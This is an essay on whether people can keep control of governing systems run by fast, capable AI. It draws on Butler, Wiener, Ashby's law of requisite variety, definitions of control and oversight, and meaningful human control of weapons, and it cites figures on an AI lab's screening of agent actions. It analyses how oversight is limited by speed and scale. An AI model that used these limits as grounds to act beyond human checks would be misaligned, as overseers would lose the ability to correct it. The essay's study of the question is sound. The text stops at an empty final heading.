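# Could people control a governing system that decides faster and better than they do?

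## The question and where it comes from

A ministry that pays disability benefit may receive several thousand claims on an ordinary morning. An official needs perhaps ten minutes to read one properly. In that time a computer system can decide all of them, granting some, refusing others and stopping payments that look like fraud. The minister is still in charge, on paper and often in practice. But if the system decides far faster than anyone can read its decisions, and decides better on average than officials did, it is hard to say what being in charge means. The same question arises for a stock exchange, where software matches orders in a fraction of a second, and for a military command whose systems pick out targets faster than its officers can check them.

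When a governing system decides faster than people do, they lose the time to review its decisions. If it also decides better, they have less reason to interfere, because an official who overrules a system that is usually right, without special knowledge of the case, will usually be wrong.

A governing system is an arrangement, public or private, whose decisions settle what many people may do or receive. The ministry, the exchange and the command all fit this definition, as does a central bank. A market does too, because the price of bread settles who can buy it, even though nobody in particular decides that price. Whether a system governs has little to do with how clever it is. A crude table of rules for housing benefit governs everyone who depends on that benefit for the rent, whereas a chess program governs nobody, even if it can beat every person alive.

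"Superpower" usually means a state such as the United States or China. Here it means any state, alliance or other actor strong enough to impose outcomes on most of the world. Superpowers deserve separate attention because they are harder to correct. Courts, a parliament or a treasury may correct a ministry that goes wrong, but the only checks on a superpower are its own internal ones and rivals who would suffer greatly in resisting it.

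An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a payments database, without a person directing each step. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of about 400,000 sessions with its own coding agent, gives some sense of how people and agents divide the work. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the company's model, Claude, made most of the decisions about how to do it. Decisions about how to do a task can still include important choices about its effects on people. If a minister orders a ten per cent cut in fraud and leaves the method to the system, the system also decides whose payments stop.

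Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, but people mostly use the term for AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work about as well as humans can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all of that work. The problem of control can arise with much less capable AI, as long as the system does one important job faster and more accurately than the people responsible for it.

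By December 2026 the handover of decisions to AI was well under way, though much of what governments had announced was still a plan. On 25 November the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a strategy for AI agents in government. According to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026), the strategy aims to move half of the government's sectors, services and processes to agents within two years, and to cut the time that government operations take by at least half. AI companies had gone further with their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) adds that no part of the work ran fully autonomously.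 About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, and a screening step checked every action before it took effect. The screening step made more than a billion decisions that month and refused about one action in 47,000.

The screening figures come from a research company, not a government, but they suggest the scale that any overseer of many agents would face. A billion decisions in a month is about 370 a second. At ten seconds per decision, the job would occupy about 3,700 people day and night, so software must be doing nearly all of it. A modest team could read the refusals, which come to roughly 700 a day, but not the actions that passed, which would include any that the software wrongly allowed.

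### Butler and Wiener

The worry is much older than computers. In the early 1860s Samuel Butler, an Englishman who later became known as a novelist, was living in New Zealand and writing for *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. He had got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas on mechanisation and evolution, he first wrote a dialogue for and against Darwin's theory. On 13 June 1863, *The Press* published a letter in which he applied the theory to machinery.

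*Darwin Among the Machines* argued that machines, like animals, have a line of descent, from the lever to the steamship and from the clumsy clock to the watch. People keep and improve the machines that serve them well, and this shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. Butler thought the "self-regulating, self-acting power" that people kept adding would one day be to machines what intellect has been to humans. People would then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected machines to look after people as a farmer looks after cattle, because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build new ones. In his account, machines gain control gradually and without a revolt, as more people each day spend their working lives tending them.

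Butler proposed destroying every machine at once. He argued that any objection that this was impossible would prove that human servitude to machines had already begun.

It is uncertain how much of this Butler meant. The letter grew into a chapter of the novel *Erewhon*, and in 1872 Butler wrote to Darwin that the chapter was only meant to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can defend an absurd proposition. Taken at face value, the last step of the argument doesn't work. People could not give up farming without mass starvation, yet they still choose what to plant. Dependence on something removes the option of doing without it, but can leave plenty of others. Still, doing without is the last resort, and people who have lost it have to rely entirely on their other options.

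Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), linked the risk of losing control of machines to the independence people give them. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, the field began with wartime work on an anti-aircraft gun. By 1949 Wiener had drafted an essay, *The Machine Age*, which remained unpublished in MIT's archives until a researcher found it in 2012. In a passage that Vice reprinted, he warned that each degree of independence people give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

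Wiener published the full argument in the journal *Science* in May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* disputes the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it does. Its counterexample is a program that played checkers (draughts). The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, and played the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights went best with winning. The programmers had chosen the factors but not the weights. After ten to twenty hours of this, the program could beat the person who had written it, although it stayed clumsy in the endgame.

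From there the argument has three steps. First, a machine can escape human control without being more intelligent than people, if it acts much faster and more precisely over some limited range. Second, people may understand what it is doing only after it has finished. Wiener allowed that they could perhaps understand any machine they build eventually, but this might take years or generations. Third, criticism that arrives after the event corrects nothing, so the slowness of human action alone means that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". Wiener compared this to a driver with working brakes who sees a wall and reacts correctly, but still hits it.

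A working brake is also useless to someone who doesn't know when to brake. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles may be unable to stand because the brain gets no signals about the position of the limbs. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

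Nothing in the factory is intelligent, and the off switch works throughout. The damage depends on how far output exceeds sales and how long the owner takes to find out, so the same delay does much more damage if the plant speeds up and the owner's bookkeeping does not. In an invented example, the plant makes 100,000 bottles a day, customers buy 60,000, and the owner finds out after six months, when about 7 million unsold bottles are in the yard. If the plant ran twice as fast, with the same sales and the same delay, there would be about 25 million.

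A counter could stop the line when the warehouse is full. Engineers often use automatic safeguards like this, such as fuses and thermostats, so human slowness alone does not make control impossible. But the counter works because somebody knew beforehand which number to watch. Wiener's conclusion allows for such foresight. If people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". On this argument, people can stay in control either by correcting the machine in time or by getting its instructions right in advance. The factory owner did neither, and his instructions were to make bottles when his aim was to sell them.

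Getting the instructions right is easy for a bottle plant but may not be for an army. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to conduct a nuclear war from war games, because there could never be enough real wars to learn from. If the scoring of the games differs from what the country's people want, the machine may choose a strategy that scores well but leads to the country's destruction.

Wiener's article also describes a problem of ability that would exist even if people and machines thought at the same speed. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Wiener also saw that a process can be too slow for people to control. A single person is far too quick and short-lived to steer political history or the development of science, where fifty years are like a day. People can lose control of a process because it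 ends in a second or because it lasts three generations and nobody sees more than a small part of it.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about AI and control often run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether anyone can control a governing system that decides faster and better than people do, in the rough sense of setting it a goal and reliably getting that result. This is Wiener's question. If the minister, the engineers and the company that built the software all lack that ability, it hardly matters which of them is officially in charge.

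Another question is whether the public can control the system. A general or a company might have firm control of a system that no voter can influence, so evidence that a system can be controlled doesn't show that the public can control it. But voters who act through a minister cannot control a system that the minister cannot control. Slogans tend to blur the difference between the two questions. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a news agency report on the Emirati programme, quotes the motto "Human leads, AI enables", which doesn't specify which human. Insiders may also have information that the public lacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined inside evidence on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the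 company let the evaluators publish their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to take the conclusions largely on trust.

The remaining question, which goes back to Butler, is whether people who have given up control can get it back. The owner of the bottle factory gets control back on the day the sales figures arrive, even if the money is gone. But if a ministry that dismissed its caseworkers ten years ago switches the software off, claims will pile up unless somebody still knows how to decide them. The answer affects which tasks it is sensible to hand over. A parliament might reasonably give a task to a system it only partly controls if it can take the task back next year, yet refuse to give it to a much better system if it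 could never take it back.

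## What it is to control something

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could switch the plant off at any moment and still go bankrupt. Whether the owner was in control depends on what control is, and people who write about losing control of AI seldom define it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set and reliably reach goals that are plausibly achievable and would not come about anyway.

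Each clause of the definition rules something out. Nobody controls the sunrise, although anyone can make it their goal and it always happens. A lottery winner got the money but was not in control, because they could not do it again. The definition also measures control by what people end up with, not by how well other things follow their instructions. In the paper's example, a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook stays hungry. By this measure the factory owner was not in control, although every machine followed instructions.

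Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to context, which opens a loophole. A government could count as being in control forever by wanting a little less each year, until it wanted only what its systems were going to do anyway. The clause about goals that would come about anyway closes part of the loophole. A government that can reach only one goal has very little control, however reliably it reaches it, so to close the rest it helps to ask whether the government could also get something quite different if it wanted that tomorrow.

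### Four conditions, and how governments fail them

Chin and colleagues give four conditions for control. The controller must be able to set goals and reset them. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough different responses for the problems it faces, which they call requisite variety. And the goals of its parts must fit well enough with the goals of the whole.

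A deadlocked parliament cannot set goals in law. If the deadlock is over one bill, the government loses control of one subject, but if it is over the budget, the government may fall. Failures to reset a goal are easier to miss. Suppose a ministry signs a ten-year contract for software that stops every payment with a fraud score above a fixed level, and learns after a year that the software is cutting off honest people. If the contract doesn't allow a different level, the ministry is stuck for nine years with a goal it no longer wants.

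Governments also seldom start with one agreed set of wants. Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, cites Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's 1973 argument that a plural society has no undisputed public good, so no policy can be objectively correct. That may be so, but people hold votes because they disagree, and a vote still gives the government a goal even if only 51 per cent chose it.

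The control loop starts with sensing, which has to cover the effects of the last intervention. A transport authority that cuts bus routes using data from its timetable app will overlook elderly passengers who never installed the app. Deciding can fail even when the information is good, as when a commander facing a surprise attack has so many reports and options that they give no order. Intervention can come too late or follow an outdated rule. In the early 2000s, civilian ambulance crews could give worse care for catastrophic limb bleeding by following their standard protocols, which lagged behind what medics were learning about tourniquets in Afghanistan and Iraq.

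Chin and colleagues illustrate a lack of variety with the Swiss air force, which in 2014 flew only during business hours. When an incident happened outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians. The aircraft were fine, but the air force had no response available at that time of day. A response also counts only if its holder would use it. If a ministry has the legal power to suspend its software but no official would dare to, the power adds nothing to the ministry's variety in practice.

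The parts of a government don't need to share its goals. A caseworker may care mostly about getting home at five, which does no harm as long as the claims get decided. Problems start when the parts' goals conflict. If a treasury dismisses caseworkers to save money while a benefits ministry hires them to clear a backlog, both can do their jobs well and produce mainly staff turnover. Targets can cause similar problems. The bank Wells Fargo was accused of pushing its staff so hard to open additional accounts for customers that they opened fake ones. Chin and colleagues also count the AI systems in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged benefit applicants for fraud as a failure of this kind.

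Safety engineers have long worried about such mismatches. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method from safety-critical industries that treats a whole organisation as a structure of controllers and the processes they control. One of its lessons is that harm can occur even when every component behaves as intended, so checking the components one by one will not reveal the problem.

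An accident can fit more than one of the four conditions. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. An engineer could call this a lack of variety, since the seal could not cope with the cold. But NASA was under pressure to fly 24 missions a year, and its managers launched despite warnings about the seal, so the accident also involved a conflict between launching often and launching safely. Someone who made only the first diagnosis would improve the seals but not change the launch schedule.

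### Ashby's law

The idea of requisite variety comes from the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who set out the theorem behind it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby pictured a game played on a table of outcomes. One player stands for the disturbances and picks a row. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible, ideally only its target. Ashby assumed that no column contains the same outcome twice, which means that the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes.

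A benefits office might have to consider six yes-or-no facts about each claimant, such as whether they have children or rent their home. That makes 2⁶ = 64 kinds of claim. The office can make eight different decisions. By assumption, the same decision leaves different kinds of claimant in different circumstances, so each decision can produce a given result, such as being just able to pay the bills, for at most one kind of claim. At most eight kinds can therefore end up with the same result, which means the 64 kinds must end up with at least 64 / 8 = 8 different results. However clever its staff are, the office would need at least 64 possible decisions to bring everyone to the same standard of living.

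Ashby preferred to count variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. In bits, where each bit is one doubling, 64 kinds of disturbance are 6 bits and 8 responses are 3 bits. The variety left in the outcomes is at least 6 − 3 = 3 bits, which is 8 outcomes again. It can be higher. If the office makes the same decision for everybody, all 64 outcomes appear.

The law also applies to communication, because a regulator cannot respond to differences it has no information about. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to the general, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, about 6 per cent of the 10 million that complete regulation would need. Even perfect intelligence would not be enough,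 because the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

All this depends on the assumption about columns, which is often false. Ashby gave a looser version for cases where one response turns several disturbances into the same outcome. If each of the office's decisions gives the same result for four kinds of claim, the minimum falls from eight results to two (6 − 2 − 3 = 1 bit). *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, subtracts a separate term for buffering, meaning variety that something absorbs passively. Ashby's example of passive defence was a tortoise's shell, against which all sorts of blows and bites have little effect.

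An off switch is an extreme case. It lets a person with a single button turn every possible fault in a machine into the same outcome, a machine that is off. This is enough only if the button works and people can live without the machine for a while.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who take it for a general truth may overlook ways of controlling things. Ashby had already granted part of this, writing that the law "owes nothing to experiment" because it is about which arrangements can fit into a rectangular table. Where its assumption holds, the law proves that people cannot control a system with too few responses of their own, but it does not prove that they cannot control a system more complicated than they are.

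### Adding variety by delegating

Ashby applied the law to dictators. He wrote that, according to the law, Hitler's own power to regulate Germany came to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said his control was total. Ashby added that the future would have to test whether this was true.

Rulers get past the limit by delegating. If eight officials each take eight kinds of claim and each have eight responses, they could in principle bring all 64 kinds to the same result. The ruler doesn't have to follow what they are doing. In Ashby's scheme, a controller chooses the target and a regulator deals with the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller gets whatever outcome it chooses without knowing anything about the disturbances. Nyholm's *A new control problem?* (2022) illustrates such indirect control with a passenger who tells a willing chauffeur where to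 go. Ashby also argued that one regulator can build another with more capacity than its own, so human ability need not limit how well people can regulate a society.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to control a system more able than themselves. A minister would not have to match the system's speed or skill, as long as the system took its targets from the minister and pursued them. But this depends a good deal on the system being as willing as the chauffeur. If the system makes mistakes or has aims of its own, its errors become new disturbances, and the minister needs enough responses to deal with them.

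Delegation therefore involves what Chin and colleagues describe as a trade-off between variety and alignment. Strict rules keep officials in line but rule out responses they might need in an unusual case. Wide discretion allows those responses but also gives officials more ways to go wrong. In a related problem that the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox, people may have to give up control of the details to keep control of a large aim. Armies have often held on to the details instead. Elkus observes that they bought information technology to become more flexible and decentralised, but generals then could not resist commanding corporals by video link.

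### Oversight, alignment and the authority to stop

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, though people often use the words interchangeably. Control is operational, works beforehand or in real time, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or through policy and governance, and it mostly finds failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. A rule that the benefits software may never stop payments to someone in hospital is control. A tribunal that restores a payment six months later is oversight, and the claimant may have lost their home by then. Some oversight can prevent harm, such as an alarm that alerts an official when refusals suddenly jump, but only if the official can then stop the refusals, which requires control.

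The line between control and oversight depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line, whom managers can describe as an outside overseer or as part of a larger system. Similarly, a parliament that reads the tribunal's reports and amends the law is running a control loop in which oversight provides the feedback. Because this loop is slow, it can control next year's decisions but not this morning's.

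Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what the people it should serve want. A perfectly aligned system that accepted no instructions might give people everything they wanted, but they would not control it, because they could not change its course if they changed their minds. People can also control a badly aligned system if they can confine it well enough, as a rider controls a horse that would rather go home. Alignment and control are still connected, because the more strongly a system pursues its own aims, the more varied the responses its controllers need.

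*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control over an AI system. Technical control is whether people can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Without technical control, an order to stop the system would have no effect. But a working off switch protects nobody if the engineer who sees a fault has no authority to use it and the minister who has that authority never hears about the fault.

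Nyholm lists several aspects of control, including understanding something, monitoring it, and being able to change or stop it, and points out that different people may hold different aspects. In a ministry, for example, the supplier may understand the software, the auditors may monitor it, and only the minister may have the right to switch it off. Together they might control it very well if they communicate quickly enough to act in time.

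### Whose control, and at what level

Whether a system is under control depends on who is supposed to have control and over which goal. If nobody in the ministry can explain why the software refuses a particular claim, or get it to ask for a different document, the minister has lost control of the procedure. But if the minister raises the benefit by 5 per cent and claimants receive 5 per cent more the following month, the minister still controls the policy. Conversely, caseworkers may follow every step the minister prescribes while the poverty that the benefit was meant to relieve gets worse.

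A claimant whose payments have stopped for no apparent reason may have lost control over their rent, groceries and plans for the next six months, even though the minister can truthfully describe the system as under control.

A loss of control at a low level sometimes stays there and sometimes spreads to higher levels. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the Titanic, which would have stayed afloat and probably reached New York with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. In the ministry, a few wrongful refusals leave the policy intact. But if the software refuses so many honest people that total payments fall after the minister has raised the rate, the minister has lost control of the policy too. A minister who watches only the totals will learn this late. Nyholm also notes that control can be more or less robust. For example, a driver may manage well only in good weather.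 Similarly, a minister's control might last through ten quiet years and fail in the first recession, when claims double and many are unlike any the software has processed before.

### A market, which nobody directs

Markets are a hard test for a definition built on goals, since nobody sets the price of bread. Chin and colleagues allow for goals that nobody declared. They say that mathematics as a field has the goal of discovering truths, because it behaves that way. By the same reasoning, a bread market might have the goal of matching bakers with buyers. This stretches the word "goal" rather far, and a market cannot choose a different one.

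It makes more sense to treat the market as something that people use to pursue their goals, and to ask what each of them can get from it. A shopper controls what she eats for breakfast, and a baker controls the price of a loaf within the limits set by competitors. A parliament that wants safe bread can get it by inspecting mills and fining the bad ones, without setting any prices. It can also pass a law halving the price of bread, but bakers may then stop baking. So the parliament controls some features of the market and not others. Full shelves don't show that it controls the supply if they would have been full anyway. A better test would be whether it could keep them full after a failed harvest.

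The participants in a market can also all lose control of it while each one's tools work as designed. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used repricing software that interacted until one book was priced at more than $23 million. Both sellers presumably wanted to sell it, and neither could at that price. They had temporarily lost control of the price, but people could still correct it even though nobody was directing the market. Either seller could have entered a new price, and Amazon, which ran the marketplace, could have set a maximum.

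### The objection that people never had control

Some writers argue that people cannot lose control of governing systems because they never had it. Chin and colleagues attribute this argument to Lee (2021) and discuss a similar view from Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that societies and political systems keep reproducing themselves by their own logic. On this view, outsiders can disturb such a system but cannot command it, and controlling politics is a fantasy.

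The objection has some historical support. No government planned the industrial revolution, and governments often miss their own targets. The political theorist Langdon Winner, whose work Elkus summarises, thought, much as Butler did, that people who depend on their machines end up serving them, which would mean that people lost control long before AI.

The reply to this objection is that people could reset the rules. Parliaments never set every wage or share price, but they could shorten the working day or close the stock exchange. Watson and Brezovec themselves recommend watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, and Chin and colleagues answer that this is already very close to control as they define it. A shepherd with a good dog moves the flock without commanding each sheep. A government that can direct a system in this way can also lose that ability, and the objection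 leaves no way to describe the loss.

This reply is sound only if the new rules have roughly the effect that people wanted. A parliament whose every reform backfires can disturb the economy without controlling it. How much control people have had over markets and states is therefore a question for historical evidence, and the answer surely varied from one country and decade to another. The objection is right that a government run by AI should be compared with what people could really change before, and how long it took them, rather than with an imaginary past in which ministers read every file.

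### When control is not a good thing

Nyholm disagrees with most writing on AI, which treats more control as better. He considers self-control a virtue, and perhaps good in itself, but he thinks control over other people is ethically problematic and the wish to control someone completely is worse. He is mainly concerned with humanlike robots, because having complete control over them could at least symbolise something bad. The worry is more direct for governing systems, since they consist partly of people and make decisions about people.

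Under Ashby's arithmetic, a ruler who cannot add responses can get the same effect by removing disturbances, which in a country may mean making the inhabitants more alike. Cutting 64 kinds of claimant to 32 reduces the minimum number of outcomes as much as doubling the number of possible decisions. This is tempting because it may be cheaper to forbid people to live in certain ways than to hire staff.

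When one party loses control, another may gain it. Chin and colleagues describe delivery drivers who form a union. For the company, the union is a possible source of misalignment, but it gives the drivers more say over their pay and working day. So whether it is bad for a government to lose control of something depends on how the government was using that control.

Control over others is often acceptable, such as a parent's control over a small child. Control of a government comes closest to self-control when citizens can dismiss the people who govern them, although those who lose the vote are still controlled by others.

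## Meaningful human control

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a commander may be in control as long as they reliably achieve a goal, such as destroying the right target with a missile. People who worry about autonomous weapons usually also want somebody to have judged that the attack was justified, and to answer for it if it wasn't. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, began to call this "meaningful human control" in 2013.

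In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets after launch without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe three objections to such weapons. The weapons may be unable to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between fighters and civilians. Some people, including representatives of the Holy See, think it is wrong for a machine, however advanced, to control life and death. When an attack goes wrong, there may be nobody a court could fairly hold responsible, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

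The term spread quickly among diplomats. Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and by November 2015 nine states wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. But supporters could mean different things by the term. The philosopher Peter Asaro held that a person must decide to launch each attack shortly before it starts. The scholar Roorda argued that an army keeps control if its commanders follow the targeting procedures NATO already uses, even if no operator takes part in the attack. Asaro would therefore say that a weapon that picks its own targets an hour after launch is not under human control, while Roorda might accept it if the planning was good.

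Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, thought that nobody could settle such disputes without a theory of what the term means. They assumed that a person's presence is not enough, because they may only be pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Even real power over a weapon may not be enough if the person misunderstands what the weapon can do.

### Guidance control

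Philosophers had been arguing about control for much longer, in the debate on free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if everything they do has causes. They have to explain how ordinary actions differ from those of a drugged or brainwashed person, which also have causes in that person's mind. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered that responsible people have "guidance control" over their actions, meaning that the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own.

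A process responds to reasons if it would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a stranger collapse in the street may recognise a strong reason to help but still stay indoors. A person doesn't need the power to bring about the other circumstances. They matter because how the process would behave in them shows what it is like now, much as testing an alarm with smoke from a match shows whether it would go off in a fire.

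People make a decision process their own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly blame them for the effects. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter knows that the coin is random and can't blame it afterwards. A brainwashed person may weigh reasons quite well, but the process isn't their own because the reasons are somebody else's.

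Fischer and Ravizza considered a single mind, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count machines as part of the process. If an officer attacks with a drone, the drone's software helps turn the officer's reasons into somebody's death, so the whole chain of people and devices has to meet both conditions, which in their version are tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour follows the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, and would still follow them if they changed. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer is watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal, and goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving at match point, switches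 off and concludes that he is this year's champion. Later the match resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief was true and reasonable, but they would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so they didn't know it.

Software can be right by luck in the same way. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies, apparently without error. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

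A weapon that has hit only legitimate targets so far may therefore still fail the test. To pass, it would have to detect whether there were children at the target, and change its behavior if its users' reasons changed, for example if the commander decided to spare a building after all. No sensor is perfect, so somebody has to decide how reliable the system must be, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the answer depends on what the system is used for.

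The tracing condition requires that each of the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who is able to understand what the system can do and understands that others may rightly blame them for what it does. That person need not be at the controls. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. An airline pilot normally leaves split-second swerves to a collision-avoidance system, but has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let the pilot do what a pilot ought to do. Pilots can't inspect everything, so designers have a duty to build systems whose limits pilots can find out. If the pilot did everything right, responsibility may lie with a designer or a mechanic.

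### Two weapons

Suppose an air-defence battery tells fighter aircraft from airliners extremely well and holds fire as soon as headquarters changes its orders. Its engineers know that it identifies aircraft by flight path and radar echo, but they assume that the army will work out where it is safe to use. The colonel in charge accepts full responsibility but believes that it relies on the identification signals that airliners send out. The battery meets the tracking condition where it stands, but it fails the tracing condition because nobody both understands how it works and accepts responsibility for its use. This failure makes no difference to anyone in the air until the army moves the battery next to an airport where airliners make unusual approaches, and nobody is in a position to object.

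Now suppose an officer launches a missile that homes in on a certain type of radar. She helped to test it. She knows that she can't recall it and that it can't tell a fighting crew from one that has surrendered, and she accepts that she will have to answer for what it does. Ten minutes after launch, the radar crew surrender. The officer no longer wants to kill them, but the missile kills them anyway. Its actions can be traced to her, so it meets the tracing condition. It fails the tracking condition because it would have done the same whatever her reasons were by then.

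If she had wanted to kill the crew whether they surrendered or not, the missile's behavior would have followed her reasons, even though they were bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is clearly guilty for that reason. Meaningful human control is necessary for using a weapon decently, but it doesn't guarantee that the user's aims are good.

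The same missile might also pass if the officer fired it at a warship from so close that it arrived in twenty seconds, since her reasons would have little time to change. Limiting where a system operates can help tracking as much as improving the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists. This supports Roorda's view that nobody has to approve each attack. But Roorda also assumes that commanders who follow the procedure will understand the weapon. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would need to consider first, and a general in the middle of a war may not have time to consider it all. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators have been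 trained.

Design teams need something more concrete to work to, and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have proposed four properties that they can build for:

- The system has an explicit boundary around the situations in which it may act, drawn on moral as well as technical grounds, and stays inside it.
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of what each of them can do.
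- Nobody carries more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system would justify.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who know that they are morally responsible.

The air-defence case lacks compatible pictures because the colonel is wrong about how the battery works. The missile lacks a boundary that would keep it away from crews who might surrender. Such a list is attractive because a team could add both without settling any philosophical question, although somebody still has to decide what belongs inside the boundary.

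### Which reasons, and what happens when they run out

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one. Other writers on meaningful human control had mostly interpreted the tracking condition in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake. Somebody under the influence of drugs or manipulation still acts on beliefs and desires but has lost the ability to respond to normative reasons. A machine that copied such a person's intentions would also copy this fault.

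Suppose a commander orders a strike on a wedding that he has mistaken for a militia meeting. A system that tracks his motivating reasons would carry out the strike, but one that tracks normative reasons would not.

Veluwenkamp is surely right about the wedding case, and the commander would presumably be grateful. Cases are harder when people agree about the facts but disagree about what the facts justify. A weapon that held fire because it assessed the whole war as unjust might be correct, but no general would call it controlled. The more a system follows what people ought to want, the less it may follow what they do want, and the tracking condition does not specify how to balance the two. One compromise would let a system question an order on factual grounds but leave people to decide what the facts justify. This works for the wedding but less well for a farmer who carries ammunition for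 the militia twice a month, because whether he counts as a civilian is partly a question of law.

Veluwenkamp also doubts that tracking can help to identify who is responsible unless reasons belong to particular people. On many versions of consequentialism they don't, because if saving lives is a reason for anyone, it is a reason for everyone. A system that tracked the commander's reasons would then track a passer-by's equally well, so tracking could not be used to tell which of them was in control. Supporters of the account can answer that commanders have reasons of their own, such as special duties to their troops, or they can rely on the tracing condition to identify the responsible person. The second reply seems safer, but it means that tracking tests only whether a system serves human reasons at all, not whose control it is under.

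Reasons can also fail to settle what to do. Suppose an army can take a bridge by either of two routes. One would probably cost more soldiers' lives and the other would destroy more homes, and the law permits both. Any small advantage, such as arriving five minutes earlier, would decide the matter if the routes were exactly balanced, but usually it wouldn't, because lives and homes have no common scale. A system that responded to every relevant reason would still have to take one of the routes, and the tracking condition doesn't determine which.

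People could settle such choices in advance with a rule, or have the system stop and ask them, which would take up some of the time it was meant to save. They could also knowingly leave the choice to the machine, as people do when they toss a coin. For a single attack that seems defensible. But a ministry's software might meet the same kind of tie 100,000 times a year. If it always favoured homeowners over tenants, the result would be a housing policy that nobody had chosen, whereas a coin would at least have treated both groups alike.

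### From a weapon to a state

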